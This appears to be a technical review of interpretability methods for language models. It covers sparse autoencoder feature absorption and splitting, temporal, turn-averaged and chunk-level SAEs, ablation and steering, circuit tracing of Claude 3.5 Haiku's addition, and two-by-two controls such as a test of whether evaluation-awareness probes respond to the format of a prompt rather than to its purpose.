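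The "short" and "starts with s" features should both be active on "short". If each has a strength of 1 and their directions are at right angles, the penalty is proportional to their sum, 2. But the SAE can tilt the "short" feature halfway towards the "starts with s" direction. One feature with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, then gives the same reconstruction, and the "starts with s" feature can stay inactive. An SAE that keeps a fixed number of features active also benefits, because it needs only one active feature here instead of two.

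The "short" feature contains the information about the word's first letter, but that feature's label doesn't mention it. A researcher who tests the general feature will find that it misses "short", and may wrongly conclude that the model represents first letters only partially. The saving is larger for specific cases that occur often, so a general feature may be inactive on the examples a researcher would try first.

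Splitting divides one concept among several features, as when one San Francisco feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became eleven narrower ones in a larger SAE. Someone who had only the larger SAE might conclude that the model had no general concept of the city.

Splitting can also inflate a count of simple features. Bhalla and colleagues searched one layer of a public SAE for features whose descriptions mention the word "the", and listed more than 30. Some may depend on context, like the feature Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical prose. But if most are fragments of one concept, a count of features includes that concept many times, and the proportion of simple features could be much higher than the proportion of simple concepts.

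The SAE in that search was a Matryoshka SAE, a design that researchers proposed partly to reduce these problems. It requires a small group of features to reconstruct the activations on its own, which encourages that group to cover general concepts, while the remaining features add detail. The long list of features for the word "the" suggests that this design doesn't eliminate splitting.

### Temporal SAEs

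Bhalla and colleagues added a further requirement, that general features should persist from one token to the next. Their temporal SAE has about 16,000 features, and a fifth of them form a high-level group that must reconstruct the activations alone, as in a Matryoshka SAE. An extra term in the loss compares this group's activity at neighbouring tokens. In a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, the term for pair $i$ is

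$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the group's activity at the later token of pair $i$ and the earlier token of pair $j$. The full loss also makes the comparison in the other direction.

With four pairs, a similarity of 0.9 between neighbouring tokens and 0.1 between unrelated ones gives a loss of 0.85. If the group had the same activity on all text, every similarity would be equal and the loss would be 1.39. The SAE therefore can't satisfy the requirement with features that never change.

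Bhalla and colleagues trained temporal SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, then tested them on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They trained probes on the features to predict a question's subject, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal SAEs were clearly better than standard and Matryoshka SAEs on the first two tasks and about as good on parts of speech.

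Some of this improvement is close to what the training rewards. The extra term trains the high-level group to distinguish tokens in one passage from tokens in others, which is nearly the same as identifying the question. The high-level features also changed less between neighbouring tokens than those of the Matryoshka SAE (0.10 against 0.15 in Gemma-2-2B), but the loss rewards exactly that. Predicting the subject is a more independent test, though a subject also stays the same throughout a question.

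The features depend on how the extraction method is trained, even when the language model stays the same. In Pythia-160M, replacing the comparison between neighbouring tokens with a plain penalty on changes between them lowered probe accuracy by 7 percentage points for subjects and 10 for question identity. Comparing each token with a randomly chosen earlier one, instead of its immediate neighbour, raised accuracy by 11 points for question identity and lowered it by 10 for parts of speech.

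Explanation scores didn't reflect any of this. In Gemma-2-2B, all three kinds of SAE scored 0.83, which fits the earlier finding that such scores carry little information about abstraction. The temporal SAE also still learned some simple features. When Bhalla and colleagues used it to compare preferred and rejected chatbot responses, the 15 features that differed most included ones labelled "the word the" and "phone numbers".

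The temporal SAE had no clear advantage on absorption or splitting either. Bhalla and colleagues say it has fewer split features than the Matryoshka SAE, but their table shows slightly more (2.19 versus 1.96), a difference well within the variation between measurements.

A feature can be persistent, staying active across a passage, without being abstract. A feature for Arabic script would stay active throughout an Arabic passage, while the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active only at particular points in a program. An extraction method trained to find persistent features would favour the script feature, even though the addition feature takes more computation.

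### One set of features for a whole turn

In June 2026, Anthropic gave a practical reason for looking at longer spans. Its researchers found many SAE features "boring" because they represented syntax or the choice of particular tokens. Even a short conversation could also produce thousands of activations to read.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on the average activation vector of a whole turn, meaning one message from the user or the assistant:

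$$\bar{\mathbf{x}} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{x}_t$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens in the turn. Averaging weakens directions that appear at only a few tokens. In a turn of 100 tokens, a direction with strength 10 at only one token contributes 0.1 to the average, while a direction with strength 1 at every token contributes 1.

They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and a collection of real chatbot conversations. They compared the turn-averaged SAE with a standard one, and both had 32,768 features. In one example, the model wrongly answers that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The features they found in the standard SAE were about digits and arithmetic.

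That looks like a feature for mistakes, but it could be for a type of puzzle that the model usually gets wrong. The two published top examples are also wrong answers to puzzles of this kind. Giving the SAE the correct answer, 88, would help distinguish the two explanations, since a feature for mistakes should then be inactive.

For a broader test, Der and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarize 2,000 turns under 24 headings, such as subject, tone, intended audience and certainty. Sonnet then judged which of two lists of feature descriptions covered each summary more completely. The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of its comparisons on average, but that figure includes easy wins against lists from a third design. It won 79.7% against the standard SAE's features, ranked by their highest activation in the turn. Anthropic's shorter account, which it presents as preliminary, gives 77%.

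When Sonnet had to match a list of features to the right turn out of ten, it was correct 95.0% of the time with the standard SAE's features and 73.9% with the turn-averaged ones. Averaging removes many of the details, such as particular words, that help to identify a text.

The coverage result depends on how the researchers prompt the judge. When Der and colleagues supplied the start of Sonnet's answer, a common way to control its format, the turn-averaged features' win rate fell to 49.1%, no better than chance. With a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, as the judge, the win rate was 82.7% with this technique and 62.7% without it. Turn-averaged features also scored higher on a measure that needs no judge, the similarity between feature descriptions and summary entries, but only by 0.663 to 0.647 over the better of the two standard lists.

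Coverage suits an SAE whose features describe whole turns, although it isn't part of the training loss. Some of the difference may also come from the labels, because the researchers showed the labelling model whole turns for one SAE and individual highlighted tokens for the other. Coverage also isn't the same as abstraction, since the 24 headings include the language of the text and the role of numbers in it, and a simple feature could describe either.

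### Features for chunks of ordinary text

*Beyond Token Scale*, from September 2026, provides the most direct comparison, because it trains five SAE designs on the same model with the same billion tokens of text. The model is Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and every SAE has 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active at once. Two designs work on single tokens: a standard SAE and a temporal one. The other three work on the average activation of a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens:

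- Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average.
- Cross-Chunk uses it to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk from the same document, which the model has processed separately.
- Joint-Chunk does both.

To measure abstraction, the researchers sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and showed a language model ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature counted as high-level if at least six texts shared a concept or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could explain them. The share of high-level features was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk, 17.2% for the standard SAE and 16.8% for the temporal SAE.

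Random sampling can't explain a difference that large, so the proportion of high-level features depends substantially on how researchers train the SAE. Still, about two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features didn't qualify as high-level. A concept such as a medical topic could also pass the test without requiring much computation.

The temporal SAE's result is surprising, given how well the SAE did in its own study. One reason may be that the sample came from all of its features, and only a fifth of those belong to the high-level group. Persistence may also improve predictions of a passage's subject without making more features abstract.

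Nothing in Mean-Chunk's loss directly rewards high-level features, so this result is more independent of the training than the temporal SAE's smoothness. Some of the study's other measures are less independent. For the explanation score, the judge is told not to look for a trigger token, which makes it hard to describe a single-token feature correctly. Cross-Chunk also did best at finding another chunk from the same document among 749 candidates. It ranked the right chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal SAE. This ability is useful because the two chunks shared few words, but the test is very close to the task Cross-Chunk was trained on.

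The study also tested whether features detect a kind of reasoning when its usual cue words are missing. For each of five kinds of reasoning, the researchers chose one feature per SAE and set a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. A language model then wrote some passages that had the reasoning without the cue words, and others that had the cue words without the reasoning. For backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another, Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the passages without cue words, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5%.

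The researchers also averaged two rates over the five kinds of reasoning: how often the features detected reasoning without cues, and how often they correctly stayed below the threshold on cues without reasoning. A feature that was never active would score 50%. The standard SAE scored 46.6% and the temporal SAE 25.9%, both below that baseline. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, better but still far from reliable.

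This test was harder for the token-level SAEs by design. The passages without cues left out the words that most strongly activated those SAEs' features, and the misleading passages included them. When the researchers changed the scoring rule to average the standard SAE's activity over chunks, its detection rate for the original backtracking passages fell by 31 percentage points, but its rate of correctly rejecting the misleading passages rose by 24 points. The researchers didn't choose any misleading cues for the chunk-level features, so the test was not equally hard for them.

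## What do steering, ablation and circuit tracing add?

Steering can show that a feature's direction is enough to change the output, and ablation can show that the model needs the feature's normal contribution. Neither method reveals much about how sophisticated the feature is, because even a feature for a single word can change the output. Circuit tracing is more informative, since it estimates which earlier features activate a feature and which later ones it affects.

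Whether a feature is sufficient or necessary depends on the context. Suppose a model's score for "Paris" is 4 points above its score for "Lyon", and two features each add 3 points to that lead. Ablating either one leaves "Paris" ahead by 1, so a researcher who looked only at the answer would conclude that neither feature was necessary. Ablating both would put "Lyon" ahead by 2. When an ablation doesn't change the answer, the model may therefore still use the feature but have a backup.

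Steering uses a feature's decoder direction but not the encoder weights that determine when the feature is active. If a feature for the word "error" and a feature for actual errors had the same decoder direction, holding either at the same value would give identical results. Ablation depends on both the decoder direction and the encoder weights, because it removes the direction only where the feature is active, but it doesn't show what made the feature active there.

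### Ablating single-token features

Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features in seven combinations of model and SAE family, with 208 layers in total. They measured how much ablating each feature changed the model's score for the feature's token, and compared this with ablating a random feature that was not single-token but had a similar average activation. In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating the single-token features lowered the score significantly more than ablating the random ones. These included all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B, but only 9 of 26 layers of the smaller Gemma-3-1B with GemmaScope SAEs.

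The effects were often small. For features that respond to ordinary nouns, the average drop was 0.063, which lowers the odds of the token by about 6%. Features for digits and numbers, which are among the simplest a model could have, had the largest drop of the main categories, 0.522, or about 40% lower odds.

The measurement is also narrow, because Cho and colleagues recorded only the score for the next token at positions where the feature was active. For a "triangle" feature, that is usually just after the word "triangle", so the ablation mostly makes the model less likely to repeat the word immediately. Removing the feature may lower that score without making the model worse at any task.

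Part of the effect may also follow from how Cho and colleagues chose the features. They selected directions that resemble a token's input vector, and Gemma 2 uses the same vectors to score output tokens, so removing such a direction should lower the token's score almost automatically. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B has separate input and output vectors and still showed the effect in 31 of 32 layers. Cho and colleagues also compared the single-token features with others equally close to a token's vector, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests.

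They then checked how far each token fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, which they read directly from the activations at the same layer. With LlamaScope SAEs, the token's rank number at most doubled (from 100th to 200th, for example) for 96% to 98% of features, compared with 62% to 71% for most of the other combinations. Cho and colleagues infer that other features make up for the missing one in LlamaScope, as in the "Paris" example.

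A feature that contributes very little would also leave its token's rank almost unchanged. This may explain the one exception among the other combinations, Gemma-3-1B with GemmaScope, where 91% of tokens kept their rank and the effects on scores were unusually small. The difference between SAE families could also come from the models, as with the counts of single-token features. Testing both kinds of SAE on the same model would separate these explanations.

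The effect of an ablation also depends on its depth in the model. In Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter. Across two Gemma models, early ablations disrupted the layers that followed 4 to 16 times as much as late ones did. A large effect on the output can therefore reflect a feature's position near the end of the model.

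### How steering a cue can look like steering a concept

A language model takes its own output as input, so a feature that makes one word more likely can change everything after it. Suppose a feature is active only on "hereby" and its direction makes "hereby" more likely. If researchers steered it strongly enough, the model might begin its answer to a question about dinner with "I hereby" and would then probably continue with a declaration or a contract. The rest of the model would have produced that legal language after the feature added "hereby", but someone reading the answer could conclude that the feature itself represents legal language.

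Single-token features can easily cause this mistake, because most of their directions make the model more likely to output that token. It can also happen when "hereby" never appears in the answer, because later layers may respond to the direction as if the word were already in the text.

Researchers could test for this by writing "I hereby" at the start of an unsteered answer. If the model continued as it does under steering, the steering result would be evidence only of the word's effect. They could also steer the feature while preventing the model from writing "hereby", to see whether the effect depends on that word. The same comparisons with "wait" would help researchers interpret the gains from steering reasoning features.

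A steering result is harder to explain by word promotion or loose association when the steered features have to combine with something else in the prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed features for Texas and activated features for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Features that only promoted their own word would have produced "California", and a loose association with the state might just as well have produced "Los Angeles". The answer suggests that Haiku combined the new state with the request for a capital.

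### Tracing what activates a feature

To trace how one feature affects another, researchers have to account for the MLPs between them, where a feature's effect depends on the rest of the input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* why testing single inputs isn't enough. An experiment on one text might show that a feature for Polish surnames helps activate a later feature, but it wouldn't show whether the later feature responds just as well to English surnames.

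They replaced the MLPs with transcoders. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output, again using a few active features at a time. At a single token, the direct contribution of feature $i$ to a feature $j$ in a later layer is then

$$f_i \, (\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is its decoder direction and $\mathbf{e}_j$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$. Only $f_i$ depends on the text. If the product in brackets is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 2 when its activation is 4 and nothing when it is inactive. Researchers can calculate the product for any pair of features from the weights alone, so they can look for English surnames without finding a text that contains one. A similar formula covers contributions that attention moves between positions.

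To test the method, Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features in GPT2-Small and tried to work out what they represented without reading any text that activated them. One feature's main inputs were features for a semicolon at the current token and for a year, a surname and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that it was active on semicolons in academic citations. The examples that activated it most strongly confirmed this, and included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

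Like the feature for "the" in mathematical prose, this feature would have a lexical purity close to 1.0 even though it depends on context. The circuit shows that the context is a surname and a year in the right places. This is direct evidence of how the model computes the feature, which the tokens that activate it can't provide.

Transcoders may also find fewer single-token features than SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues read the top examples of 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from one layer of Pythia-410M, without knowing which were which. They judged that 16 of the SAE features and 6 of the transcoder features responded to a single token regardless of context. The sample is small, but the result fits the evidence that the extraction method affects how simple the features are.

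### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used a later version of the method, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which connects the active features by their estimated effects on one another and on the output. They then remove the least important parts of the graph.

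When Haiku completed "calc: 36+59=", the graph had two main routes to the answer:

- A rough route estimated the size of the sum. One feature was active when Haiku was adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and it contributed to a feature for sums near 92.
- A precise route found the last digit. One feature was active when Haiku was adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it contributed to a feature for sums ending in 5.

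A sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 together give 95. Lindsey and colleagues call the features that combine two inputs "lookup table" features, because they work like entries in a memorized addition table.

These labels rest on unusually complete evidence, because the researchers recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Within that set, they avoided the usual difficulty of finding an unbiased sample.

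The lookup features also show that a feature for a sum needs more than one step of computation. Suppose a feature took its input directly from the two numbers $x$ and $y$. Before the activation rule sets low values to zero, its value would be the sum of a part that depends on $x$, a part that depends on $y$, and a constant:

$$h(x,y) = u(x) + v(y) + c$$

It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

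For the feature to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left must be positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. With a threshold of zero, the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model needs an intermediate step to get a feature for "the sum is 5", and the lookup features provide it.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two routes by reversing the sign of some features' activations in Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for a first number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98 with confidence. Suppressing the features for rough size weakened the size estimate but did not affect the last-digit route.

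The answer 98 is what Haiku would get if it treated both numbers as ending in 9, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a second number ending in 9 should have produced an answer ending in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. The experiments support the separation of the two routes better than they support any explanation of a particular wrong answer.

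When asked how it got 95, Haiku described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which didn't match the graph. A model's explanation of its calculation is therefore weak evidence of how it calculated, and that includes the explanation Sonnet gave when researchers steered its addition feature.

### The same calculation in other contexts

Lindsey and colleagues found that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active on text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so Haiku predicted it would end at minute 45. In a table of costs that rose by about $9,000 a month, the feature was active after the $26,880 entry, where the next entry would begin with 35.

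The most closely examined case was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku predicted the year 1995. The journal published one volume a year starting in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. The graph contained five features from the simple addition problems, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the lookup features for 6 and 9 with those for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998.

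This is stronger evidence than a list of top-activating examples. With a list, researchers choose the label after reading the texts, and a shared word or format may explain all of them. Here the label came from ordinary sums, and it correctly predicted the last digit of a date after the swap. The citation contains neither a plus sign nor 1959, one of the two numbers in the sum, so no list of activating tokens could explain why the feature is active.

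Swapping the features would have had the same effect if one just made the model write a number ending in 5 and the other a number ending in 8. The lookup feature's activity on ordinary sums counts against this simpler explanation, because it depended on the digits 6 and 9, not just on a sum ending in 5. The researchers could check the citations in the same way by finding one that requires 7 + 8. The lookup feature for 6 and 9 should be inactive on it, even though the year would again end in 5.

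It is also unclear how consistently Haiku reuses the feature. Lindsey and colleagues found these texts by looking at where the feature was active, and they say there was "often" a reason to expect a sum ending in 5. They don't report how often, or how many hidden sums of this kind fail to activate the feature.

Circuit tracing can also show that a model uses simple features for something sophisticated, such as planning a line of verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made Haiku end the line with "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.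 The "green" feature is active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it would probably score 1 or 2 for complexity.

### Where the replacement model falls short

An attribution graph describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features stand in imperfectly for the original model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model on text where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases.

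To study a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the replacement model's activations and output match the original exactly. These terms have no interpretation, so their contribution remains unexplained. The two models may still reach the answer by different steps, so the researchers also test the graph on the original model. Changes in the final output are the best check, because the experiment's design guarantees that some of the measured effects between features will agree with the graph.

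The graphs also don't show why attention moves information from one position to another, because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original model and keep them fixed. The graph for the *Polymer* citation can show Haiku adding the numbers, but Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does the arguably more sophisticated part, recognizing that the text calls for addition and which numbers to add.

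Lindsey and colleagues also selected the cases they published. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present the cases as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as typical examples. Other researchers can look for similar mechanisms in open models with the software introduced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups.

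### What the weights show about a feature

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study features' effects on attention without running any text through the model. They compare each feature's direction with the weights that the next layer uses to decide which positions to attend to. This identifies features that could direct attention to a few specific targets or attract it from later positions.

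They then ablated some of these features on the text that activated them most. Ablating a feature that directs attention typically changed the relevant attention pattern at least 43 times as much as ablating a similar feature from the same text. For features that attract attention, the change was typically 9 to 37 times as large. A label based on top-activating examples would miss these roles.

Liu and Deng also compare each feature with the model's token vectors to find which input tokens should activate it and which output tokens it makes more likely. They call a feature "semantic" if its ten closest tokens are similar in both spelling and the model's own representation, and if its effect falls mainly on a few tokens. This is nearly the opposite of a test for abstraction, since a feature for feelings of togetherness might fail for having tokens that are too varied. One feature that passed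 had "Ex", "ex" and "EX" among its top tokens.

About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, but that share depends on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. The pattern across layers is more reliable. The share was high in early layers, lower in the middle and high again near the end, which fits other evidence that the middle layers are least tied to particular words. In Llama-3.1-8B, early features mostly matched input tokens and late ones mostly matched output tokens.

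In most layers of the Gemma models, the "semantic" features were less involved in attention than the other features. A feature that looks meaningless when researchers read its tokens may therefore still help move information. But weights alone can suggest connections that the model never uses. Ameisen and colleagues found strong weights between features that are never active together, which they call interference. Liu and Deng calculate attention between every pair of features in a layer, including pairs that may never occur in the same text, so their ablations are better evidence of a feature's role than the weights.

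## What evidence would confirm or refute a claim of understanding?

To test a claim of understanding, researchers need text in which a concept and its surface cues occur separately. They usually occur together in ordinary text, so a feature that responds to the cues looks much like one that responds to the concept. Most of the missing controls for the code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would use such text, either buggy code that lacks the usual signs of a bug or correct code that has them.

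### Crossing a bug with its cue

In this invented example, an SAE has two features, A and B, both labeled "variable used before assignment". In Python, a function with this bug (the concept) stops with a message that includes the word "UnboundLocalError" (the cue), which programmers often quote when they ask for help.

Researchers could write 100 short functions that set a variable to a number and then print it. Reversing the two lines creates the bug:

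```python
def show():
    print(total)
    total = 5
```

The correct and reversed versions contain the same tokens, so their tokens alone don't distinguish them. Adding the comment "# UnboundLocalError" to a copy of every function gives four groups of 100. The table shows how often each feature is active in each group.

| Functions | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Bug and cue | 90% | 85% |
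| Bug only | 15% | 75% |
| Cue only | 80% | 10% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% |

The effect of the bug is the difference it makes to a feature's activity, averaged over functions with and without the cue:

$$\text{effect of the bug} = \frac{(p_{\text{both}} - p_{\text{cue only}}) + (p_{\text{bug only}} - p_{\text{neither}})}{2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of functions in a group that activate the feature. For A, the bug raises $p$ by 10 percentage points when the cue is present and 14 when it is absent, an average of 12. For B, the bug raises it by 75 and 74, an average of about 75. The cue raises $p$ by an average of 77 points for A and about 10 for B. So A mostly detects the cue word, and B mostly detects the bug.

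A significance test alone could give the wrong impression. With 100 functions in each group, A's 12-point effect has a standard error of about 3 points, so researchers could correctly report that A responds to the bug. They would also need to report that the cue affects A more than six times as much.

Features A and B would be hard to tell apart on ordinary text. Suppose the word appears with 95% of buggy functions, because people mostly post such functions to ask about the error, and with 5% of clean ones. A would then be active on 86% of buggy functions (0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 15%) and 5% of clean ones. B would be active on 85% of buggy functions and 1% of clean ones. If half the functions were buggy, classifying them by whether the feature was active would be correct 91% of the time with A and 92% with B.

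Among 1,000 buggy and 1,000 clean functions, only about 100 would have the bug without the word or the word without the bug. Researchers could search for those functions instead of writing new ones, but they may differ from the rest in other ways.

The averages can also hide an interaction between the bug and the cue. A third feature might be active on 85% of functions with both, 5% with either one alone, and 1% with neither. The bug and the cue would each have an average effect of 42 points, but the feature would be nearly useless for finding bugs in functions without the cue. It might represent bug reports. Researchers should therefore publish all four rates.

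The test covers only the cues that researchers think of. In the buggy function, `print(total)` is also the first place where the name "total" appears, so B could be responding to new names rather than to the bug. A function that contains only `print(max)` would help separate these explanations, because `max` hasn't appeared before but is built into Python, so the code is valid. Testing every combination of the bug and two cues takes eight groups, and adding a third cue takes 16.

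Ma and colleagues apply the same logic to reasoning features when they require activity on paraphrased reasoning and inactivity on reasoning phrases alone.

### A real two-by-two test

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies this design to a probe instead of an SAE feature. Earlier studies trained probes to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests, and took the probes' accuracy as evidence that models represent when someone is evaluating them. But test questions usually have a fixed format, such as multiple choice, so the probes might have learned the format.

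Devbunova varied the purpose and format of prompts independently, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The test questions came from standard benchmarks, and the ordinary requests came from a collection of chatbot conversations. Another language model rewrote some of these requests as benchmark questions. For evaluation prompts in a casual format, Devbunova used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The table shows how often two probes classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation. The effects in the last two rows are calculated with the formula above.

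| | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect of purpose | 2 points | 96 points |
| Effect of format | 97 points | 3 points |

The standard probe's training data contained only benchmark questions and casual requests, so purpose and format always matched. The probe behaves like an extreme version of feature A. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect, which suggests that the probe responded to layout rather than style.

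The second probe is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. Both kinds of ordinary request came from the same chatbot conversations, but the casual evaluations came from a different source than the benchmark ones, and the probe saw examples of all four kinds in training. It could have learned to recognize opening lines from one dialogue collection without representing anything about evaluation. Testing the probe on casual evaluations from a new source would help check this. The invented Python test avoids the problem because every function appears in all four groups. The opening lines used as casual evaluations also give little sign that anyone is testing the model, and Devbunova describes this group as an approximation.

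Small flaws in the test text can also distort the result. Some of the rewritten requests accidentally included parts of an answer. The standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed these, and 94% to 95% afterwards.

### Further results for and against the claim

The claim that Feature B represents a variable used before assignment would need more than one good result, because the 100 functions used to test it are all short, similar and in Python. The following results would strengthen or weaken the claim.

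| Test | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions fixed in advance | The bug has the predicted effect on new functions | The effect shrinks towards zero on new functions |
| Unseen programming languages | B is active on the same bug in JavaScript | B is active only in Python, although the model recognizes the bug in both languages |
| Random network | The same search finds nothing comparable | The same search finds a feature that does about as well |
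| Known positive case | The test accepts a feature that is known to track its concept | The test rejects it, so a failure by B would mean little |
| Intervention | Changing B changes predictions about this bug and little else | Changing B has no effect, or disrupts unrelated answers as well |

### Fixing predictions in advance

An SAE with 65,536 features gives researchers many chances to find a pattern by accident. If none of the features responded to the bug, about 655 would still pass a significance test at the 1% level. The researchers could then pick the one with the most convincing examples.

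Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on intuition and should turn their intuitions into clear hypotheses that a test could refute. After many published results in psychology failed to replicate, psychologists began to register their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, a stricter practice that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) presents as a model for interpretability.

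For B, researchers could commit to a bug effect of at least 50 points and a cue effect of at most 20, on functions that nobody used to choose the feature. They would also have to fix how strong an activation counts as active and where in the function to measure it, since the position can greatly affect the result. When Vasson and colleagues compared code with edited versions that removed a variable's role, probes at the variable's name ranked the pairs correctly 50% to 59% of the time, while probes at the end of the statement did so 79% to 92% of the time. The name often comes before the expression that determines the role, so the information needed to identify the role may not be available yet. Researchers who measured only at the name could wrongly conclude that the model never represents the role.

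Some recent studies of grammar choose features using one set of words and test them using another. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses different sentence templates and words to select features, validate them, test them and confirm the result. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026), a search for six features that could control a verb failed to meet the researchers' own standard. They extended the search to twelve features and evaluated 333 more combinations. After that many attempts, a good result on the original words would have been weak evidence, so they stopped changing the group and tested it on words that the search hadn't used.

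### Unseen programming languages

An unseen language here means a programming language that the researchers didn't use to choose or label the feature. The model should still process code in that language well, because otherwise an inactive feature could just reflect the model's inability to process the code.

JavaScript would be a good choice for testing B because the same bug can occur with or without an error message. If a function prints `total` before declaring it with `let total = 5`, JavaScript stops with an error. If the declaration is `var total = 5`, JavaScript prints "undefined" and continues. Both versions use the variable before assigning it a value, so B should be active on both, while a feature for upcoming error messages should be active only on the `let` version.

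A probe that works in several languages may not work in a new one. Vasson and colleagues trained probes on code in several languages and found that performance differed greatly by language. For variables that step through a predictable sequence, the AUROC was 0.972 in Python and 0.682 in JavaScript. They left for future work whether the probes transfer to languages absent from the training data.

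### Controls with a known answer

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, and the result was obviously false because the salmon was dead.

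*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing results from a trained network with those from a network that can't contain the supposed mechanism. For B, researchers would randomize the model's weights, train a new SAE, and search all its features for the largest effect of the bug. They must repeat the whole search because B could too easily beat one arbitrary feature from the random network. If the largest effect in the random network were 60 points, B's 75 would be unimpressive.

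A would probably have a counterpart in the random network, because Heap and colleagues found that features in random transformers stay close to single tokens. B should be much harder to reproduce. But comparing a trained model with a random network can only rule out that the architecture and the input produce the feature by themselves. It can't distinguish a trained model that represents the bug from one that has learned a more complicated cue. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests comparisons with partially trained models and partly random networks, which could show when the feature appears during training and which layers it depends on.

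Probes need another control because, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, a probe can reach high accuracy by memorizing which words have which label. To test for this, researchers can give each word a random label and train the probe to predict it. If the probe learns random labels as well as real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence that the model represents the concept.

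A positive case checks for the opposite mistake of rejecting a feature that does track its concept. Small models whose mechanisms researchers have worked out are good candidates. Beckmann and Queloz describe one that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever a sum is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, so the answer is 13. At first the model memorized its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

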